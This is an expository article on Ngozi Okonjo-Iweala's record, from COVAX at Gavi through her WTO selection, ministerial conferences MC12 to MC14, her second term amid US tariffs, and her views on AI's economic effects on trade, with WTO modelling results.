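Seth Berkley, Gavi's chief executive, said the idea for COVAX came up over drinks in Davos on 23 January 2020 (Michigan Public, *COVID vaccine rollout and pandemic preparedness assessed in new book, 'Fair Doses'*, 2025). The scheme was meant to stop rich countries from buying up the first COVID-19 vaccines. Countries that could afford vaccines would buy them through COVAX, and donors would pay for the other countries' doses through a fund called the Advance Market Commitment. Combining orders would give COVAX bargaining power, and buying several different vaccines would protect its members if one failed.

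Okonjo-Iweala chaired the board meeting of 30 July 2020 that settled COVAX's structure. The board agreed that 92 low- and middle-income economies could receive donor-funded vaccines and that Gavi's staff would run the scheme (Gavi, 2020). Before the meeting, more than 175 organisations and individuals had protested that civil society had been left out of its governance (MSF Access Campaign, *Open letter to Gavi Board Members*, 2020). In November she co-chaired the first meeting of the council of self-financing countries. She was also a special envoy on the pandemic for both the African Union and the World Health Organization. Her Gavi term ended on 31 December, before COVAX had delivered any vaccine, and José Manuel Barroso, a former president of the European Commission, succeeded her.

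COVAX aimed to deliver about two billion doses in 2021 and delivered roughly half. The poorer countries received 833 million doses against a target of 950 million, according to 3ie, a research organisation that helped to evaluate the scheme. Most of the shortfall was therefore in doses for other countries, many of which had bought directly from manufacturers.

The annual total does not show how long the poorest countries waited. A later evaluation for Gavi found that 88 per cent of high-income countries had begun vaccinating by the time low-income countries first got vaccines. COVAX eventually supplied 74 per cent of all doses in low-income countries, but by the end of 2023 only 36.1 per cent of people there had received a first dose.

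The earlier evaluation for Gavi concluded that COVAX lacked the market power it had counted on. COVAX could not raise cash immediately in 2020, when rich governments were signing contracts, though it had pledges of more than $10 billion by the end of 2021. It also relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, whose exports largely stopped in the spring of 2021 when India kept vaccines for its own epidemic. Okonjo-Iweala shares responsibility for the design, since she chaired the board that approved it, but she had little control over the contracts and export restrictions that did the most damage, and she had left before India's exports stopped.

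### What a Director-General can do

While COVAX was taking shape, the WTO was looking for a new leader. The Director-General heads the Secretariat and chairs the committee that oversees trade negotiations. The holder can bring members together or suggest compromises, but cannot make rules, punish a country that breaks them or put a proposal into force. As a candidate, Okonjo-Iweala acknowledged that the post has "no direct decision-making authority" and offered to use its influence "proactively", TheNigeriaLawyer reported.

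The limits come from the consensus rule, under which a decision passes if no member present formally objects. Any of the WTO's then 164 members could block one. Okonjo-Iweala defended the rule in July 2020, arguing that countries are more likely to carry out what they have agreed to. She blamed the deadlock on a lack of trust between members, according to TheCable's *Five things we learnt from Okonjo-Iweala's pitch at WTO*, and thought a few early agreements could restore that trust.

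Consensus had also allowed the United States to disable the WTO's appeals court. When one government accuses another of breaking trade rules, a panel hears the case, and the loser can appeal to the Appellate Body, which normally has seven judges, three of whom hear each appeal. The United States complained that the judges had exceeded their powers and blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, too few remained to hear a case. Since then, a losing government has been able to keep a ruling from taking legal force by appealing it, because no judges can hear the appeal. The European Union, China and some others set up a substitute in 2020, but it covers only the members that join.

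The previous Director-General, Roberto Azevêdo, left at the end of August 2020, a year early. Members could not agree on a temporary replacement, partly because the United States insisted on an American, according to CFR, a New York think tank.

### The selection

Eight governments nominated candidates. In July each candidate gave a speech of up to 15 minutes to the General Council, the WTO's main decision-making body between ministerial conferences, and then took questions from members whose names the chair drew from a box. The chair, David Walker of New Zealand, and two other ambassadors then consulted members privately in meetings known as "confessionals". Members named the candidates they preferred, four in the first round, two in the second and one in the third, but could not register a vote against anyone.

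| Consultations in 2020 | Who left the race | Who remained |
|---|---|---|
| 7–16 September | Jesús Seade (Mexico), Abdel-Hamid Mamdouh (Egypt), Tudor Ulianovschi (Moldova) | Five candidates |
| 24 September–6 October | Amina Mohamed (Kenya), Mohammad Al-Tuwaijri (Saudi Arabia), Liam Fox (United Kingdom) | Okonjo-Iweala and Yoo Myung-hee (South Korea) |
| 19–27 October | Nobody | Both, with Okonjo-Iweala ahead |

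On 28 October Walker told members that Okonjo-Iweala "clearly carried the largest support" and that it came from every region and level of development. He recommended her appointment but gave no count. An unnamed source told the Geneva trade reporter D. Ravi Kanth that more than 100 members had preferred her (Kanth, 2020, *US blocks selection of Nigeria's candidate to be next WTO DG*).

The United States refused to join the consensus. Its envoy, Dennis Shea, called the process opaque and said that members, not three ambassadors, should choose the Director-General. The public US case for Yoo, South Korea's trade minister, rested on her experience. She had spent 25 years as a negotiator and policymaker, and the WTO needed someone with "real, hands-on experience in the field", according to USTR's *Statement from the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative on the WTO* (2020).

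The United States may have had other reasons for its veto. Bloomberg News' *U.S. sows more WTO turmoil by vetoing front-runner for top job* reported that people close to Robert Lighthizer, President Donald Trump's trade representative, said he thought Okonjo-Iweala too close to free-trade internationalists such as Robert Zoellick, her former boss at the World Bank. In CSIS's *The WTO DG Race*, William Reinsch, a former US trade official, suggested that Washington might also be holding out for concessions on the appeals court or other complaints, but no such bargain followed.

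WTO rules allowed a vote, which Okonjo-Iweala would probably have won, but members had never chosen a Director-General that way. As Reinsch explained, small countries and frequent objectors such as India get much of their influence from consensus and did not want a precedent for overriding it. In 1999, members had ended a similar deadlock by giving two rivals three years each in the job. They disliked the result enough to design the selection process they were now using.

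Walker postponed the appointment meeting he had called for 9 November. By then Joe Biden had won the US presidential election, and members waited for the change of government. On 5 February 2021 Yoo withdrew after consulting Washington, and the Biden administration announced its "strong support" for Okonjo-Iweala, IISD (2021) reported. The General Council appointed her by consensus on 15 February. She took office on 1 March, according to the WTO's *History is made* (2021), though Wikipedia's information box gives 8 March.

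### Did she lack trade experience?

Lighthizer told the *Financial Times* that Okonjo-Iweala was "somebody from the World Bank who does development" and had no "real trade experience". She had already answered similar remarks in July, saying, "I am a trade person." She had worked on trade policy reform at the Bank, Nigeria's customs service had reported to her as finance minister, and she had helped negotiate the common external tariff of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc. John Campbell, a former US ambassador to Nigeria, wrote in *Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala* (2021) that her work as minister made Lighthizer's claim "not altogether credible".

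Her examples show that she had trade experience, but they do not make her Yoo's equal as a trade negotiator. Running customs is different from bargaining over WTO rules, and she had never represented a country at the WTO. Seade, who had helped negotiate the WTO's founding agreements and the new North American trade pact, told members in July that this was "not the time for learning curves". He warned that trade negotiators would quickly sideline a leader who did not know the details.

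She gave a better answer in her presentation, recorded in the WTO's *Minutes of Meeting* (2020). She argued that if the WTO's problems were purely technical, its many experts would have solved them long ago. The problems needed political solutions, she said, and she had experience of negotiations with high political stakes, such as the Paris Club debt deal. The argument fitted the WTO of 2020, where governments understood the appeals dispute and still could not settle it. But it set her a demanding test, because it implied that a skilled political negotiator could get members to change their positions.

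### MC12 and the fisheries agreement

Okonjo-Iweala's first test was the twelfth ministerial conference (MC12), which the pandemic had delayed by two years. It opened in Geneva on 12 June 2022 and was due to end on the 15th. She kept ministers negotiating, often in small groups and through the night, until they reached agreement early on 17 June.

WTO members adopted an agreement on fisheries subsidies and a decision on COVID-19 vaccine patents. They also agreed not to restrict exports of food bought by the UN's World Food Programme for humanitarian aid, and extended the e-commerce moratorium, a temporary agreement not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. They set a goal of having a working dispute system by 2024.

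Members had been discussing fisheries since 2001. Government subsidies keep fishing companies profitable, which lets boats keep fishing where there are too few fish to cover their costs. According to WRI's *WTO Agreement to Tackle Harmful Fisheries Enters into Force* (2025), the agreement bans subsidies for illegal, unreported or unregulated fishing, for fishing overfished stocks unless the government has measures in place to rebuild them, and for fishing on parts of the high seas that no regional body regulates.

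The agreement leaves out the broader subsidies that help create oversized fleets. A government may keep paying for fuel and new boats for a legal fleet that fishes a healthy stock, even as the fleet grows. The ban applies only when the authorities recognise the stock as overfished. The draft before ministers had covered such subsidies, but India wanted a 25-year exemption for developing countries, and members dropped those provisions to save the rest. The agreement therefore only partly meets the UN goal for 2020, which included ending subsidies that contribute to overcapacity and overfishing (IISD, 2025).

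The Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies took effect on 15 September 2025, after two-thirds of WTO members had ratified it. Brazil, Kenya, Tonga and Viet Nam supplied the last ratifications, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *The General Council of the World Trade Organization Officially Announced the Entry* (2025). The agreement binds only the members that have accepted it, and India and Indonesia, major fishing nations, had not done so by that date. Developing countries are safe from legal challenge for two years over some subsidies in their own waters. The agreement will lapse if members do not agree on broader rules within four years of its taking effect, unless they decide to keep it.

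Most of the credit for the text belongs to the negotiators, including Santiago Wills, the Colombian ambassador who chaired the fisheries talks. Okonjo-Iweala had made fisheries a priority in her campaign, and she extended the conference, which gave ministers time to settle for the narrower version. She then pressed governments to ratify it.

### The vaccine patent decision

In October 2020 India and South Africa had proposed suspending much of TRIPS, the WTO agreement on intellectual property, during the pandemic. Their proposal covered patents, copyright, industrial designs and trade secrets for anything used to prevent, contain or treat COVID-19, according to C-IP2 (2022), an intellectual property centre at George Mason University. The United States backed a waiver for vaccines in May 2021, but the European Union and others resisted.

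The June 2022 decision was much narrower. Governments could already let a local company make a patented product without the owner's permission, usually in return for payment, but most of the output normally had to stay in the country. If a factory made 100 million doses under such a licence, it could export fewer than 50 million. The decision allowed a developing country to export all 100 million to other developing countries until June 2027. It also removed the need to seek the patent owner's agreement first and confirmed that a government could authorise such production by executive order.

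The decision's main addition was the freedom to export. Medicines Law & Policy's *WTO Covid-19 TRIPS Decision* expected the simpler procedures to help the few countries without workable licensing laws, but judged that the decision did not substantively expand existing rights. All developing countries were eligible, but a footnote further weakened the decision by encouraging those that could already make COVID-19 vaccines, and so could have started production soonest, to give up the right to use it.

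Campaigners criticised the decision mainly because it did not cover tests or treatments and gave manufacturers no access to trade secrets, although copying a complex vaccine requires production know-how as well as permission. Sangeeta Shashikant of the Third World Network wrote in *TRIPS Decision comes up short* that the decision fell "severely short" of the original proposal. Drug companies objected that patents had not caused the shortage, which had ended by then, and that weakening them would discourage research before the next pandemic.

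No country is known to have used the decision. This supports the campaigners' view that it was too narrow and too late to matter, and gives little sign of the harm to research that companies feared. But the lack of use does not prove that patents were irrelevant in early 2021, when vaccines were scarce and the decision did not yet exist. Countries also had to do legal work at home before they could use it, and *The WTO TRIPS Decision on COVID-19 Vaccines* (Correa and Syam, 2022) sets out what that involved. Members missed their own six-month deadline for deciding whether to extend the decision to tests and treatments, and in early 2024 they accepted that they could not agree.

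Okonjo-Iweala had more influence on the talks over a COVID-19 intellectual property waiver than on fisheries. When talks among all members stalled, she brought together India, South Africa, the United States and the European Union. A draft leaked in March 2022 was described as a compromise among the four, but it later emerged that only the EU had endorsed it. On 3 May she decided to put the text forward for further negotiation anyway, according to a critical timeline by Feminists for a People's Vaccine (2023).

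The text she chose helped shift the debate from a broad waiver to patent licences. But the broad waiver had been stuck for well over a year and could not have passed over European objections. She probably made an agreement possible by accepting a weak one. It gave the WTO a success to announce but did not increase the supply of vaccine.

### MC13

The next conference, MC13, met in Abu Dhabi from 26 February to 2 March 2024, again running more than a day late. Ministers approved the entry of Comoros and Timor-Leste, which brought the membership to 166. They extended the e-commerce moratorium for up to two more years and let countries that leave the "least developed" category keep some of its benefits for three years. Separately, 72 members brought into effect rules to make licensing procedures for foreign service companies clearer and simpler.

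Members could not agree on the larger subjects. The broader fisheries rules left over from Geneva remained unsettled, with India again seeking a 25-year exemption. Agriculture talks stalled over India's demand for a permanent right to buy food for public stocks at supported prices, which exporting countries feared would push subsidised grain onto world markets. More than 120 members wanted to add to the WTO's rules an agreement on investment procedures that would bind only its signatories, but objections from India and South Africa were enough to block it.

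Okonjo-Iweala used much the same methods in Abu Dhabi as in Geneva, including small meetings and extra time, but with far less success. This was partly because members had to face some of the hardest questions, which they could leave out to reach agreement in Geneva. Her theory that early successes would build trust did not hold up well, since two substantial agreements in 2022 had not made the main opponents more flexible two years later.

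She also could not restore the WTO's appeals court, the Appellate Body. Members negotiated over dispute reform throughout 2023 and repeated their commitment at MC13, but the Biden administration, which had backed her appointment, continued to block new judges. The 2024 target passed without a working Appellate Body.

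## Second term: tariffs, stalled talks and her views on AI, 2024–2026

In September 2024, with fisheries and the appeals dispute still unresolved, Okonjo-Iweala announced that she would seek a second term to complete "unfinished business". The WTO's African Group had called in July for the appointment process to start early. The process normally begins nine months before a Director-General's term ends, which would have been December 2024, and can last about six months. Petter Ølberg of Norway, the General Council's chair, opened it on 8 October. Nobody else had entered by the 8 November deadline, and on 29 November all 166 members reappointed her by consensus. Her new term runs from 1 September 2025 to 31 August 2029, according to the UN's *WTO / DIRECTOR-GENERAL APPOINTMENT* (2024).

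Donald Trump won the US presidential election three days before nominations for WTO Director-General closed. Trade sources told Reuters that members had sped up her reappointment so that he could not block it (Farge, *WTO chief Okonjo-Iweala reinstated for second term as trade wars loom*, 2024). His first administration had opposed her in 2020, and Robert Lighthizer, his former trade representative, had since called her "China's ally in Geneva". She replied that she hoped all 166 members believed she was their ally.

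Ølberg denied that members had rushed to get ahead of Trump's inauguration (Palmer and Busvine, 2024, *WTO approves Okonjo-Iweala for potentially fraught second term*). The process began four weeks before the election, so it was not a reaction to Trump's victory. But his return was already a clear possibility in October, and the normal timetable would have given his administration months to object, so the sources' account is plausible.

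### Tariffs and US funding

Okonjo-Iweala said she was looking forward to working with Trump and saw common ground on intellectual property. He took office in January 2025 and soon raised tariffs on most US trading partners. She could not order him to withdraw them, so she mainly issued warnings and appealed for calm. In a statement on 3 April, she said that the year's new tariffs could shrink world goods trade by about 1 per cent in 2025, and that retaliation could worsen the decline.

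World goods trade instead grew by 4.6 per cent that year. Most governments negotiated with Washington and did not retaliate on a large scale, importers bought early to avoid the tariffs, and demand for computer chips soared. She continued to warn about retaliation. In September 2026 she cited a WTO estimate that world GDP could fall by 7 per cent and trade by 20 per cent if retaliatory tariffs eroded the trading rules further and the rules broke down (Motsoeneng, 2026, *WTO chief warns Trump tariff war risks 7% global GDP hit*).

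The United States also stopped paying into the WTO's budget for a time. Reuters reported in March 2025 that the country had paused its 2024 and 2025 contributions, which were due to cover about 11 per cent of the budget. Okonjo-Iweala's Secretariat responded cautiously that it had plans for operating when dues went unpaid.

### Does 72 per cent of trade still follow WTO terms?

Okonjo-Iweala told CNN in an October 2026 interview that 72 per cent of world goods trade was still taking place "on most favoured nation terms" (THISDAYLIVE, *Okonjo-Iweala*, 2026). Under the most-favoured-nation (MFN) rule, a WTO member charges the same tariff on a product from any other member, unless an exception such as a free-trade agreement applies. In her April 2025 statement, she had put the share at 74 per cent, down from about 80 per cent at the start of that year.

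The United States buys only about 13 per cent of the world's imported goods. If it had moved all those purchases from MFN to other terms and nobody else had changed anything, the MFN share would have dropped from 80 to 67 per cent. The actual fall of eight percentage points is more than half of that maximum.

The figure excludes services. It also does not measure how high tariffs are, since a country that doubles a tariff for everyone still trades on MFN terms. Nor does it measure whether governments obey other WTO rules, such as those on subsidies. Some of the remaining 28 per cent also complies with WTO rules, because the WTO permits free-trade agreements. Okonjo-Iweala concluded from the figure that the system was resilient, but when she asked herself whether it was robust, she answered, "I don't think it is."

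### MC14 in Yaoundé

After her reappointment, Okonjo-Iweala said that negotiators in Geneva should settle most of the old disputes themselves and leave "only 1 or 2 files" for the next ministerial conference. She hoped for a breakthrough on agriculture there and, if necessary, a final agreement on dispute settlement. When MC14 opened in Yaoundé, Cameroon, on 26 March 2026, ministers had few decisions to make because the negotiators had finished so little. The e-commerce moratorium was almost the only substantive decision before them, according to Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026), by the trade specialists Peter Ungphakorn and Robert Wolfe.

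The moratorium dated from 1998 and was only a political promise, so no government could bring a WTO case against a country that charged duties on, say, a downloaded film. Jose (2026), in *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*, explains that it became harder to renew as digital trade grew. It cost governments little in 1998, when few products crossed borders digitally, but several developing countries later began to worry about losing tariff revenue and the freedom to build their own digital industries. Members also disagreed on whether the promise covered the value of the film or only its transmission.

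Ministers had agreed at MC13 that the moratorium would end at MC14 or on 31 March 2026, whichever came first. The United States wanted to make it permanent, while India and South Africa wanted it to expire. Both sides made concessions in Yaoundé, which narrowed the dispute to the length of an extension. The United States supported an extension to the end of 2030, with a review after four years. Brazil and Türkiye would accept only the usual two years.

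USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) said 164 members had agreed to the longer extension but Brazil and Türkiye had blocked it. That describes the final stage, but the United States had also rejected the two-year renewal that Brazil and Türkiye offered.

The conference ended without a deal at about 1 a.m. on Monday 30 March, more than 12 hours late, according to an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News, *WTO talks in Yaounde ends in failure with no significant deals*. Ungphakorn and Wolfe's article gives 31 March, but its photo caption gives 30 March, as does the US statement issued later that day. The moratorium lapsed when the conference closed. Ministers also failed to agree on agriculture or a plan for reforming the WTO.

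"We simply ran out of time," Okonjo-Iweala said. Ungphakorn and Wolfe, who thought the result worse than they had expected, replied that this usually happens when a meeting is deadlocked. They mainly blamed the leading governments, which had pledged commitment to the trading system but done nothing about it themselves. Jamieson Greer, Trump's trade representative, said the conference had confirmed that the WTO would play "only a limited role" in future trade policy.

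In a paper that the WTO circulated on 24 September, Cameroon wrote that most ministers at each of the last four conferences had left after about two days, before the decision-making began. It suggested preparing the political questions earlier and reserving ministers' time for issues only they could settle. Early departures cast doubt on Okonjo-Iweala's practice of extending conferences, since extra hours are less useful once the people who can make concessions have gone home. But the four conferences include MC12, which produced several agreements, so early departures cannot fully explain the failure in Yaoundé.

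### Smaller groups and the reform talks

In May 2026 Türkiye said it would no longer block a temporary extension of the moratorium. The General Council still did not revive it that month (Dress, 2026, *Global trade faces new questions as WTO digital trade moratorium lapses*) or at its October meeting. Countries may now charge duties on downloads without breaking a commitment to all WTO members, though Jose thinks they are unlikely to start immediately because such duties are hard to collect.

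Some members have made narrower promises to one another. A US-led group, which had 23 members by May, agreed not to charge these duties within the group from 8 May. Separately, 67 members decided in Yaoundé to start applying their own Agreement on Electronic Commerce, which permanently bans such duties between them. They want to add the agreement to the WTO's rules, but that requires consensus, and other members have blocked it.

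Okonjo-Iweala entered this dispute when she agreed to be the agreement's depositary, the official who keeps the text and records which governments have ratified it. At the General Council in July, India and Pakistan objected to the use of WTO staff and institutions for an agreement that members had not approved. She replied that her role complied with international law and that no WTO rule prevented it, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). She also urged the 67 to resolve the matter with the other members. In October the United States argued that she had no authority to accept the role, and the European Union defended her, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026).

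A depositary's work is largely clerical. The objection is still serious, because countries such as India lose some of the influence that consensus gives them if groups of members can make agreements and use the WTO's staff to run them. But barring such agreements lets a single member keep willing governments from working together inside the WTO.

The wider reform talks are stuck on similar questions. Members broadly want to keep consensus but disagree on most of the details, including what needs reforming, according to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026). The United States wants to change the MFN principle, the rule behind Okonjo-Iweala's 72 per cent figure. The WTO's (2026) account of a meeting on 23 October was fairly hopeful and described "a clear shift" towards more substantive discussion. Four days later, Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) described the talks as having many ideas but, so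 far, little prospect of agreement. Earlier in October, Ølberg, who had led the talks before Yaoundé, had said he was not really optimistic.

WTO members adopted a declaration on 30 October on Aid for Trade, which helps developing countries build their ability to trade. The WTO's *Global Review concludes with a declaration on partnerships for trade and development* (2026) reported that Okonjo-Iweala called it an example of renewing the organization "brick by brick". It was the first agreement among all members on the subject in 20 years, but it dealt with assistance and funding, which divide members less than tariffs or farm subsidies do.

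On 30 November she told the Trade Negotiations Committee, which she chairs, that substantive negotiations had not yet resumed in any area. Fisheries seemed closest. The chair of those talks hoped to begin negotiating over a written text early in 2027, while the chair of the agriculture talks was still looking for a way to restart them. She asked members to use 2027 to regain momentum before MC15, due in 2028, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026).

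### Her argument about AI

Okonjo-Iweala set out her views on artificial intelligence most fully in her foreword to the WTO's *World Trade Report 2025*. She argues that AI can lower the cost of trading, raise productivity and create new services for countries to export. But many people and regions did not get an adequate share of the gains from earlier globalisation, and she thinks this has much to do with today's trade tensions. She fears AI could repeat this pattern, because many low-income countries lack the technology and capacity to take part in digital trade.

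A survey by the WTO and the International Chamber of Commerce in the same report gives some support to her concern. About two-thirds of the firms surveyed in high-income economies used AI, compared with less than a third in low-income ones. The survey covered only 158 firms worldwide, too few to give reliable figures for the poorest countries.

Her main remedies are to close gaps in digital access, invest in workers and make national AI regulations more compatible. She also wants trade policy to give all countries access to AI tools and to the new markets that AI creates. The WTO has a joint project with the World Bank to support digital trade in Africa. It also has a $50 million fund with the International Trade Centre that helps women in developing countries export using digital tools. Within the Secretariat, she has set up a Digital Trade and Frontier Technologies Hub to follow developments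 and assist members.

These programmes are small compared with the problem. The WTO does not build power stations or broadband networks, and its members set their own tariffs and regulations. Its economists point to one obstacle that trade policy could remove, the tariffs of up to 45 per cent that some low-income countries' WTO commitments allow on goods needed for AI. These rates are legal ceilings, and importers may pay less.

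### What the WTO's economists modelled

In her foreword, Okonjo-Iweala cites a projection that AI could increase trade by nearly 40 per cent by 2040. The figure comes from simulations by WTO economists, who obtained increases of 34 to 37 per cent. Bacchetta, Bekkers and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing AI for inclusive growth*, explain that these percentages compare trade in 2040 with what it would be that year without advances in AI, not with today's level. An extra 37 per cent by 2040 means AI adds about 2 percentage points to annual trade growth for 15 years.

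The model increases trade in three ways:

- AI makes trading cheaper by helping with translation, customs rules, logistics and contracts.
- AI takes over some tasks from workers, which raises productivity, especially in industries that trade a lot.
- A new "AI services" industry grows to about 2 per cent of world output. A few regions produce most of these services, so other countries have to import them.

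Cheaper trading accounts for about half of the increase. Some real-world evidence for this effect comes from eBay. When it introduced machine translation, the quantity of US exports sold through the site to Spanish-speaking Latin America rose by 17.5 per cent, according to research cited in the WTO's report.

The economists ran four scenarios, which differ in how far poorer countries catch up:

| Scenario | What poorer countries catch up on | World trade | Low-income countries' exports | Low-income countries' GDP | High-income countries' GDP |
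|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | Nothing | +33.7% | +23.9% | +7.6% | +13.7% |
| Policy catch-up | Half the gap in digital infrastructure and policy | +35.5% | +29.9% | +11.0% | +12.2% |
| Technology and policy catch-up | The same, plus part of the productivity gap in tasks done with AI | +36.7% | +31.9% | +15.3% | +12.4% |
| AI services catch-up | Productivity in producing AI services | +35.6% | +30.0% | +11.0% | +12.2% |

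World trade grows by similar amounts in every scenario, but low-income countries' GDP gain is twice as large in the third as in the first. The results support Okonjo-Iweala's emphasis on access and wider use. They also suggest that poor countries gain much more from using AI well than from building their own AI industries, since their GDP is no higher in the fourth scenario than in the second.

Better digital access may not explain the whole difference between the first two scenarios, because the economists also assumed that AI raises productivity most for high-skilled workers in the first and for medium-skilled workers in the second. This change may also help explain why rich countries gain less in the second scenario, although their own digital networks do not change.

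The projected trade increase is less certain than the narrow range of 34 to 37 per cent suggests. A year earlier, a WTO study had projected only 14 per cent by 2040. The economists attribute the difference to changes in the model, including the new AI services industry and more ways for AI to cut trade costs. They based the productivity gains on a study by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, whose estimates range from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68. Daron Acemoglu and his colleagues expect about 0.07. If they are right, trade would grow much less than projected.

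The simulations are also relevant to her worry about workers. Wages rise for all groups, and the pay gap between high-skilled and low-skilled workers narrows by 3 to 4 per cent because AI takes over more of the skilled work. But the return on capital rises by about 14 percentage points relative to wages, so the owners of machines and data centres gain more than workers.

### Chips and the trade figures of 2025 and 2026

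In her October 2026 interview, Okonjo-Iweala said that AI-related goods, such as semiconductors and processors, had contributed 42 per cent of the growth in world goods trade in 2025. That trade grew by 4.6 per cent, though as late as October 2025 the WTO had expected about 2.4 per cent, according to its *AI goods and frontloading lift world trade in 2025* (2025).

By her figures, AI goods added about 1.9 percentage points to trade growth and other goods about 2.7. Other goods alone contributed more growth than the WTO had forecast for all goods, so the AI boom was not the only reason trade withstood the tariffs. Growth remained strong in the first quarter of 2026, at 3.2 per cent, compared with a forecast of 1.9 per cent for the year.

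She was unsure how long the boom would last and said it might be "a bit of a bubble", according to IANS's *Global trade defies tariff shocks, says WTO chief* (2026). She added that the benefits were going mainly to East Asia and North America, and that leaving the rest of the world out of AI could become a problem. The boom comes largely from building AI systems, while her economists expect most of the gains by 2040 to come from using them, so it does not yet confirm their projections.

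Okonjo-Iweala's statements on AI are about its economics. In her foreword, she calls for "responsible" use of the technology and less fragmented regulation, but neither the foreword nor her reported remarks of October 2026 cover AI safety in the narrower sense, such as the misuse of powerful systems or loss of human control over them.
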